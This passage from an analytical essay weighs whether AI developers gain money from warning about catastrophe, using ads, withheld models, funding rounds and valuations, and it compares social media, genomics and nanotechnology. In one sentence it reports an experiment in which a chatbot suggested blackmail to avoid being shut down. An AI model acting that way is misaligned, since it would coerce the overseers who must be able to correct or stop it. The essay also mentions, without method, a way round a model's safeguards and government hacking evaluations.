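Like Lovely's review of executives' statements, these results count against the idea that companies across the whole industry profit from fear. But the sample leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no listed shares when Saeri and colleagues chose it. The researchers also finished searching for documents in February 2026, months before extinction became front-page news. A company's silence about misalignment is difficult to interpret, because the company may think the risk trivial or think that mentioning it would frighten investors.

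### An advertisement with gravestones

In July 2026, during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland, Anthropic aired a television commercial that came close to being a warning about AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that it opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether people can trust AI, over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions".

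Serazio found themes of efficiency and empowerment in the AI commercials he studied, so Anthropic's is unusual. It is the clearest case of a developer buying airtime to associate its own product with death, and the company presumably expected a return. Landymore thinks the aim was to persuade viewers that Anthropic's people are "the good guys in the industry". That is the responsible-guardian mechanism, which doesn't require viewers to think Claude is more capable.

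The opposite assumption, that fear threatens sales, explains the commercial just as well. In March a Quinnipiac poll had found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. A company worried about that fear might acknowledge it and then offer comfort, as airlines do with nervous passengers. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that people have "a lot of hard questions about AI" and that it was the company's job to address them, which fits this explanation. The results of Anthropic's own audience tests, if it ran any, would help to decide between the two explanations, because advertisers commonly ask test viewers separately whether a product seems more capable and whether they trust its maker.

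It started badly as publicity. One widely shared post mocked the company for raising the question of stopping a superintelligence and then showing gravestones for half a second. Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire". As a competitor, he had reason to criticize it, but a rival who believed that fear sold AI might have been expected to copy the idea.

Anthropic's reputation for caution has brought in some money and staff. Its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Both are among the most influential donors to groups working on AI safety. Coxon joined the company because of that reputation, according to The State of AI. These people already took the danger seriously, so nobody had to convince them that the technology was powerful. They chose Anthropic because it seemed to share their concern.

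### Paying to make the fear go away

Other conduct suggests that companies and their backers think fear drives customers away. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) repeats Newport's report that some of the more sober investors had asked founders, off the record, to stop terrifying the customers they needed. The reasoning is plausible. An early investor may like the idea of owning part of something dangerous, but an office manager could lose their job for choosing software from a reckless supplier. However, the evidence is weak because it consists of anonymous remarks made to Newport and repeated on a marketing site.

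Companies kept warning of catastrophe as the share sales approached, although the same article had predicted in June that "existential" would give way to "enterprise-grade". In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, and in October the word "existential" appeared in the prospectus. Executives did soften their forecasts about jobs, as Newport noticed, so investors may have objected only to warnings that customers saw as threats to themselves.

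Anthropic told investors that public opinion could hurt it. Its chief financial officer met potential buyers of its shares before the prospectus came out, and Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would describe public hostility to AI and its data centres as a "key risk factor". It would be odd for a company convinced that alarm was good for business to list the effects of alarm as a risk. But a warning can attract investors while angering voters, and the company could consider that trade-off worthwhile.

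Anthropic has also lost business over limits it set on its own products. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By June the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). This shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for some of its principles, but it doesn't show whether talk of extinction is profitable, because the dispute was about what customers may do with Claude.

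The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that OpenAI, Meta and technology figures allied with Trump back super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. These committees call people who warn about AI "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, who has started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

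OpenAI would have little reason to fund the opponents of independent campaigners if those campaigners were advertising its product for free, so this funding counts against the view that the company profits from fear. Some of the campaigners also reach large audiences. One YouTube creator made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He put "murder" in the title instead of "blackmail", and the video reached 10 million views.

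However, the super PACs want minimal restrictions on the industry, and they may be fighting the campaigners' proposed laws without caring much what the public believes about AI's power. They also accuse the campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, so part of the spending may be ordinary rivalry between companies. A developer could, without contradiction, welcome the impression that its technology is extremely powerful and also pay to defeat politicians who act on that impression.

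Huang's complaints are similarly hard to separate from his interests. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people stirring up fear must have ulterior reasons. He said he didn't know the reasons but suspected the companies wanted relief from laws that already bind them. In an interview with Ezra Klein, he called such predictions "hurtful" and said they might scare young people away from college.

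Weeks earlier, Huang had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. His tone had since hardened, but the two statements are consistent, because a person can think extinction by 2030 impossible and still favour caution. If Huang believed that fear brought money to his customers, he would have a reason to keep quiet. But by September Amodei and Altman were also calling for a slowdown, and he may have been objecting to that because it would mean fewer orders.

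## AI labs that warned: withheld models and fundraising

Leading developers have twice announced a language model but refused to release it because people might use it to do harm: OpenAI with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Outsiders eventually tested both models and could compare the results with the warnings, which helps in judging whether developers overclaim.

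### GPT-2

GPT-2 wrote text by predicting one word after another. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam, but did not predict a catastrophe. OpenAI also reported that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

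OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and published a version 8% of its size. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought OpenAI was being prudent, while others called it a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, described a largely negative reaction among academics in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Some of them accused OpenAI of seeking media attention.

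Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions while partner universities studied the risks. A larger version has more parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It was withholding the full model because of possible misuse. |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model about this good. |
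| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. |
| November | 1.5 billion (full model) | Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version. |

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full version of GPT-2. One partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had found them doing it.

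OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could fool readers, but it seems to have overestimated how soon anyone would exploit that. Withholding the full model does not explain the lack of misuse, because from August anyone could download a version that readers found almost as credible. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable, so the uneventful release of GPT-2 is poor evidence about later models.

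The episode was odd as a sales pitch, because OpenAI was still a non-profit with no product to sell, and it gave the full model away that November. But it did want staff and money, and its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Less than four weeks later, on 11 March 2019, it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

There is direct evidence against a damning reading of that sequence. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed his chief executive about OpenAI, saying he had become very worried about Google's lead in training large models. The email, which an antitrust case against Google later made public, shows that he was worried about a competitor rather than GPT-2.

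### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was much stronger than the one about GPT-2, and easier to check. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wrote that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe if that ability spread to careless or hostile users.

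Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software before anyone attacked it. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and sells the people below it a shelter for $100 million, but conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

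Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use. After that, it would charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Those prices were two and a half times what Anthropic charged in June for a comparable model on general sale, which gives some support to Altman's claim that the shelter was expensive.

The most useful early check came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and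 completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In the April tests, nobody was defending the simulated networks and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

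The evidence is mixed on Newport's complaint that Anthropic exaggerated how exceptional the model was. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that in one academic test on 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. By May, then, a competitor had a model with about three-quarters of Mythos Preview's success rate on that test. This weakens any claim that Anthropic had no close competitor, but it supports the warning that others would soon have the same ability.

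### Did Glasswing find real flaws?

On 22 May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious, so a count based on the model's own ratings would have overstated the number of serious flaws by about 60%. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, and 75 of them had been fixed by then.

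Mosk's study, published in November, uses a shared register of software flaws rather than Anthropic's counts. Companies publish their flaws there, usually once they have a fix. Mosk compared disclosures by 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with those by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models, from six months before the launch to six months after it. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the 13 was due to the model.

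On this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month than the average of 29. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose by about 150%. The firms' own security teams each published about 4 flaws a month before they had the model and 32 afterwards. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

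The size of the estimated effect depends on the comparison group. When Mosk compared the 13 firms with 26 other large firms outside China, the estimated increase was only about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have received the model in June. The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and publish under stricter national rules.

Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because the 13 firms published many more flaws that nobody attacked. The number of exploited flaws stayed roughly the same, at about 6.5 a month over a three-month window. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

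Anthropic's claim about what Mythos Preview could do has therefore held up well. Its claim that a public release could have done severe damage remains untested, because attackers never had the model. That claim is more plausible because repairs have been slow, so attackers using a public version might have found flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

An accurate warning can also be good marketing. Withholding the model is evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic gave something up by doing so, and it may have had other reasons to limit access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks. No rule published in advance therefore required Anthropic to withhold the model. It may also have been short of computing power. When it put a model of the same class on general sale in June,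 it rationed subscribers' use and promised more "if capacity allows".

### When officials believed it

The June model was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that separate AI systems would watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, apparently after learning of a way round these safeguards. Anthropic could comply only by switching the model off for everyone.

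Anthropic then played down the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It described the flaws found by this method as minor, said that other companies' public models could find them too, and called Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. The April warning was about a model without the new safeguards, so the two statements are consistent. But if seeming dangerous helped Anthropic in every setting, it would not have hurried to compare its best product to its competitors'.

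Anthropic restored access to its models on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then it had filed for its public offering. Bove noted that the possibility of the government switching off the models again could hinder the offering.

### Who paid for the first laboratories

Fear of AI brought early money to the companies that now lead the field, but people who feared AI supplied only a small part of what those companies eventually raised.

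Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. The two found an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute. Elon Musk also invested. He told CNBC in 2014 that he was not looking for a return and wanted to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous.

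In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people would discuss the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Yudkowsky had spent years warning that such a machine would probably kill everyone, so Altman may have been teasing him. If Altman was right, though, this is an example of both a belief effect and a money effect, because people who read about the danger came to believe that someone could build AGI, and some of them then funded the attempt. It doesn't support the intent claim, because Yudkowsky wanted the opposite result.

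OpenAI's founders also worried about who would develop AI first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that later became public, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they announced pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI has since said that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. One of those donors, the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave $30 million in 2017 to reduce the risks of advanced AI. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, nearly a hundred times what all the donors had given.

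Anthropic followed a similar course. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led the next, which raised $580 million. Like Tallinn, he was a large donor to work on catastrophic risks.

In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity alongside the $7.3 billion he had raised. The two early rounds made up less than a tenth of that. Much of the rest came from Amazon and Google, which also sold Anthropic computing power and so had an ordinary commercial reason to invest.

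The early money probably mattered more than its share of the funding suggests, because the company needed it to get started before Amazon could invest. But these donors and investors were trying to make AI safer, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a pension fund or bank that buys shares for profit would act.

### Seventeen days

The New Republic based its argument about commercial investors on the timing of two events. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on rogue AI, weapons of mass destruction and other dangers, on 26 January 2026. On 12 February, 17 days later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

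Investors had agreed on the price before the essay appeared. On 7 January, CNBC reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet, the outline of a deal, at a valuation of $350 billion. The February valuation was that sum plus the $30 billion of new money. Investors usually spend weeks or months arranging a purchase this large, so few could have started because of an essay they read in late January.

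Anthropic raised $30 billion, up from the $10 billion that CNBC had reported it was planning to raise. The essay might have attracted some of the extra investors, but sales growth was a more obvious reason to invest. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February.

A gap of 17 days is also not very surprising. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic announced a large investment about once every three months. An essay published on a random day in that period would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of preceding an announcement by 17 days or less. Amodei and his colleagues issue warnings often, so at least one was likely to fall just before a funding round.

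The same method can show that optimism raises money. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI could cure diseases and end poverty. Six weeks later Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic.

The next funding round might give critics a stronger case. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bove, about two and a half times the February figure. The Mythos warning came between the two valuations, but it came with news of an exceptionally capable model, which might have raised the valuation just as much by itself.

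### Valuations with and without warnings

If warnings add to a developer's value, investors should pay more per dollar of revenue for companies that issue warnings. The table compares developers' valuations with their yearly revenue, using run rates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The figures come from company announcements and financial results, press reports and year-end share prices.

| Developer | Warns of extinction? | Date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
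|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| Anthropic | Yes | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI | Yes, though less consistently | March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) | Yes | December 2025 | $3.8 trillion (Alphabet) | $403 billion (Alphabet) | 9 |
| xAI | Sources disagree | February 2026 | $250 billion, including the social network X | not separable from X's | – |
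| Meta | No | December 2025 | $1.7 trillion | $201 billion | 8 |
| Mistral | No | September 2025 | $13.7 billion | $0.4 billion (February 2026) | 34 |
| DeepSeek | No | December 2025 | none; its owner, a hedge fund, paid for it | not published | – |

Sources disagree about whether xAI is a lab that warned. Its founder, Musk, warns of extinction, but some defenders of the labs list xAI with Meta as a company that does not advertise the danger.

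Investors valued Mistral, which does not warn of extinction, at about the same multiple of revenue as OpenAI and a higher multiple than Anthropic in February. Mistral's true multiple in September was probably even higher, because its revenue grew between then and February. Among companies that earn most of their money from advertising, Alphabet's multiple was only slightly higher than Meta's.

Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled between September and February while the company continued its warnings. Its revenue nearly tripled over the same period, which more than accounts for the increase, and its ratio of valuation to revenue fell from 37 to 27.

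Warnings could still be worth something to investors. Faster-growing companies usually sell for higher multiples, and a small company can grow faster than a large one. Mistral may also be worth extra to European customers who do not want to depend on American suppliers. With so few companies, and multiples ranging from 27 to 37 among the three independent laboratories, a premium of 10% or 20% for warning of catastrophe would be undetectable.

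The labels are also crude. Alphabet's value depends mainly on its search engine, and few of its shareholders are likely to have bought the stock because Hassabis worries about extinction. Altman warned more in 2015 than in 2024, so a single "yes" for OpenAI hides the change that would be most useful to study.

### The public offering

Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company in its November 2026 offering, but raised $81 billion, far more than in any of its private rounds. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, four times its February valuation.

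Investors had known about the prospectus's warnings for weeks, so the warnings do not explain the 17% gain on the first day. MiniMax, a Chinese developer less known for talking about extinction, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares more than doubled on their first day. MiniMax was a much smaller company in a different market, so its gain does not show that staying quiet about extinction raises a developer's market value.

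No developer with comparable revenue, growth and models has kept quiet about catastrophe, so Anthropic has no fair comparison. Its offering does show that investors will buy shares in a company that warns of extinction, and Mistral and MiniMax have attracted investors without such warnings. But comparing Anthropic with Meta or Mistral cannot show whether it would have been worth, say, $1.3 trillion or $1.7 trillion at its offering if it had warned less.

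## Warnings about earlier technologies

Older industries offer more varied comparisons than AI companies do. Critics have said that social media companies can control people's minds and that microscopic machines might consume the planet. Cigarette makers and airlines, by contrast, tried to keep their customers from thinking about the risk of death.

### Social media and mind control

Vinsel aimed much of his 2021 essay at critics of social media, including the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff argued that companies such as Google and Facebook record what people do, predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions to advertisers. She wrote that the companies learn to steer behaviour as well as forecast it, because the safest prediction is one they can help to bring about. In her New York Times article *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*,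 she called the platforms "hyper-velocity global bloodstreams" into which anyone could introduce a virus.

*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, made a similar case. In its acted scenes, operators in a control room choose what to show a teenage boy to keep him on his phone. The film's main interviewee was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. In an earlier talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he said that a handful of people at a few companies "will steer what a billion people are thinking today".

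Vinsel objected that advertisers would love people to think they are so powerful. Facebook sells influence over its users, so a critic who says it has too much influence repeats its sales pitch.

Facebook's best-known experiment on its users suggests that this influence is real but small. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of randomly chosen users. The experiment covered 689,003 people, including control groups whose posts were hidden at random from their feeds. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. The effect size was 0.02 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw fewer positive posts would write less positively than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared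 with 50% if hiding posts had no effect.

Many people were angrier about the method than impressed by the result. Inder Verma, the editor of the journal that published the experiment, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. That is a good reason to criticise Facebook, whether or not the company has great power over its users' moods.

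Small effects can still matter when a company has a billion users. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed millions of Americans a message with pictures of friends who had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that it raised turnout among those who saw it by about 0.4 percentage points. An effect that size could decide a very close election, but it falls far short of controlling voters.

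### Do targeted advertisements work?

Advertisers find it hard to tell how much influence they are buying. Suppose 5% of people who have been looking at running shoes would buy a pair this week anyway, and an advertisement raises that to 5.1%. The advertiser sees that 5.1% of those who saw the advertisement bought shoes, compared with perhaps 1% of the public, and may conclude that the advertisement multiplied sales by five, when it added one sale per thousand people who saw it.

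Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, makes the same point in an interview described by Podchaser. He says that a company that shows advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders has found the right audience, but that this does not make it a "mind controller".

eBay tested its paid search advertisements by switching them off in some parts of the United States. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015) that the advertisements attracted new and occasional customers. But most of the money was spent on regular customers who would have come anyway, so on average the advertisements lost money.

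There is also evidence for Zuboff's view. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues matched Facebook advertisements to people's personalities, which they inferred from people's likes. Matched advertisements produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But one of the campaigns reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase in a rate that low is valuable to a cosmetics company, but it hardly amounts to control. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than chance, had chosen who saw each version, so the audiences may have differed in other ways.

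These measurement problems make Vinsel's objection more plausible. Buyers who can't easily measure an advertisement's effect have to rely partly on the seller's reputation, which critics may improve by calling the seller irresistible.

### Doctorow's version

In 2020 Doctorow published a short book in reply to Zuboff. In his summary, Pluralistic's *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), he accuses her of giving the technology companies "far too much credit". He thinks they have power because they are monopolies. If a dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them without any mind control, because they look nowhere else.

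The disagreement affects what governments should do. As Doctorow reads Zuboff, machine learning has given the companies a permanent advantage that breaking them up would not remove. If she is wrong, her warning could protect them from a breakup, the remedy that would hurt them most. They would then benefit financially because officials believed her, even if no advertiser or investor did. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, thought Zuboff and Doctorow were both right, since surveillance is harmful in itself and the monopolies are damaging too.

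Doctorow later brought investors into the argument. According to Belshaw, Doctorow wrote in 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors" the idea of a mind-control ray, technology so good at making people buy things that investors will pour money into his company. In this case, the company itself makes the boast. Showing that critics add to its value would require evidence that investors believed the boast more readily after hearing critics make it as an accusation.

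### Facebook's shares after Cambridge Analytica

The closest thing to a market test came in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and used it to profile American voters. The story was a privacy scandal, but it also included the claim that Facebook's data could help win a presidential election, which should have made the stock more attractive to investors who cared mainly about the company's power.

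| Date in 2018 | News | Facebook's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Last close before the reports | $185.09 |
| 19 March | First trading day after them | down nearly 7% |
| 20 March | Coverage continues | down another 2.5% |
| 26 March | US regulator confirms an investigation | company worth over $100 billion less than before the reports |
| 26 April | Good first-quarter results | up more than 9% |
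| 10 May | – | back above $185.09 |
| 6 July | – | record close of $203.23 |
| 26 July | Disappointing second-quarter results | down nearly 19% |

Most of the percentages come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which summarises a shareholder lawsuit. Fortune (2018) reported the loss of $100 billion. The prices come from Bloomberg News' *Facebook shares recover from Cambridge Analytica scandal* (2018) and Brittany Shoot's *Facebook Stock Closes at $203, an All-Time Record High* (2018).

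The market's decline explains little of Facebook's first fall. Lucinda Shen (2018) reported in *Why Facebook Suddenly Shed $35 Billion in Value* that Facebook was down about 6% during the day on 19 March, when the S&P 500 was down about 1.4%. With a β of 1.2, the abnormal return was about −4.3%. Alphabet, which also sells targeted advertising, was down nearly 4%, and Snap and Twitter also fell. If the scandal had taught investors that targeted advertising was more powerful than they had thought, these companies' shares should have risen.

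Investors seem to have feared new regulation. Mogharabi, an analyst at Morningstar, wrote in *Facebook Falls 7% on Data Scandal* (2018) that the controversy could strengthen the case for Europe's new privacy rules and make similar demands more likely in the United States. When Zuckerberg testified before the Senate on 10 April, Facebook's shares rose 4.5%, their largest gain in nearly two years. Investors may have concluded from the senators' questions that Congress would not do much.

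The recovery by May does not show that the scandal was good publicity. Facebook had just reported a 49% rise in quarterly revenue, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook shares bounce back to pre-scandal level* (2018), and nearly all of that quarter came before the scandal. The July fall is harder to interpret. Facebook did not attribute its slower growth simply to Cambridge Analytica, but shareholders argue that the privacy revelations caused the fall. An appeals court held that their argument was plausible enough to proceed, though no court has decided whether it is true.

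Jeleskovic and Wan (2024), in *The impact of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data scandal*, ran an event study of 37 American technology companies. The companies' total abnormal return averaged 0.9% over the first four trading days and had disappeared by the sixth. This gain may partly reflect the benchmark, the Nasdaq 100 index, which includes Facebook. If Facebook made up 5% of the index, its fall of nearly 7% would have lowered the index by about 0.35%, and a company whose shares hadn't moved would seem to have beaten the market by that much, compared with an average first-day gain of 0.42%.

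In the best-documented episode, talk of Facebook's power coincided with a large loss, but there is no way to tell from it what the talk would have done without the scandal. Zuboff's book and *The Social Dilemma* would be better tests because neither revealed a new breach, but readers and viewers discovered them over many months. No published study seems to have measured their effect on Facebook's value.

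### Paying people to study the danger

The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of a person's DNA, began in 1990 with money set aside to study its ethical, legal and social implications. James Watson, its first leader at the US National Institutes of Health, had promised 3% of the budget for this, and Congress later required at least 5%. People worried that insurers and employers would discriminate against anyone with genes that raised their risk of disease, and some feared a return of eugenics.

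Ethicists, lawyers and social scientists clearly gained. The project cost about $2.7 billion, so 5% would have been $135 million, a large sum in fields where researchers may need little funding beyond their salaries. Vinsel's complaint about academics describes at least their incentives well in this case. But much of the work concerned real problems, and in 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information.

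The scientists who wanted to sequence the genome may also have gained by promising to spend 5% of their budget on studying the dangers. If a project has a 90% chance of being funded, and giving up 5% of its budget raises that chance to 95%, the expected funding for its main work rises slightly. On this account, the promise helped the project by calming fears in Congress. But there is no way to test whether Congress would have funded the project without the promise, and it had strong medical reasons to do so.

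In March 2000, President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that raw data on the human genome should be freely available. Celera, a company racing the public project to sequence the genome, lost about a fifth of its market value in a day. The statement made investors doubt that Celera would own the results, although it cast no doubt on the power of genetics.

Warnings about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules, were more spectacular. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they might turn all living things into "grey goo". In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a much larger audience in an essay for *Wired*.

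In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The act also ordered a study of responsible development that had to consider self-replicating machines. A critic could cite this as evidence that fear of grey goo convinced Congress that nanotechnology was powerful.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that Joy's warning raised nanotechnology's perceived value. Clinton had announced a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay, and its supporters talked mostly about new materials, medicine and economic competition. Drexler's book might still have raised interest in the field years earlier. But it promised extraordinary wealth and medical cures alongside the danger, so the effect of its warning is hard to separate from the effect of its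 promises, as it is when a warning comes with a product launch.

Some leaders in nanotechnology thought the fear of grey goo did harm. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had founded a company to make carbon nanotubes, argued in 2003 that Drexler's machines were impossible and accused him of frightening children. A developer who believed that this fear attracted money would have had less reason to criticize it publicly.

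In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave two universities about $11 million for research centres on nanotechnology's effects on society. This was about 0.3% of what the nanotechnology act had authorised, a much smaller share than the genome project set aside for such research. Any extra money that the risk brought to either technology is a guess, although the money for studying the risk is easy to trace.

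### Software that claims to read emotions

A warning may help a product most when it doesn't work. In *To Be, Or Not To Be*, Sharma (2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems sold for tasks that no AI could ever perform. One of his examples is software marketed as able to recognise people's emotions, usually from their faces. Much of it relies on the theory that each emotion has a distinct facial expression shared by everyone, but later research has repeatedly contradicted this. For example, a person may scowl when they are angry or when they are trying to read small print.

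Many critics of this software say it is biased. Sharma cites research that found it worked less well for some age groups and recommended more inclusive methods so that the technology could reach its "potential". A company can respond by collecting more varied faces and advertising a fair emotion detector, in which case the criticism helps sell a product that still cannot detect what people feel.

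The same problem arose when the European Union drafted its AI Act. The first draft would have required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition, and to protect the data. Opponents of emotion recognition argued that such rules could legitimise a practice with hardly any scientific basis, since people tend to assume that a regulated product works. They campaigned for a ban and won a partial one, which forbids emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but has exemptions, including for some police work.

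Sharma's reasoning is persuasive, but he offers no evidence that accusations of bias increased sales. He does cite a forecast that the market will exceed $70 billion by 2030, but it comes from a market-research firm and is the kind of number Vinsel warned critics against repeating. In a counterexample, HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces after privacy campaigners complained to the US government about the practice. The campaigners had called the method both unproven and unfair, so it is unclear which criticism was effective.

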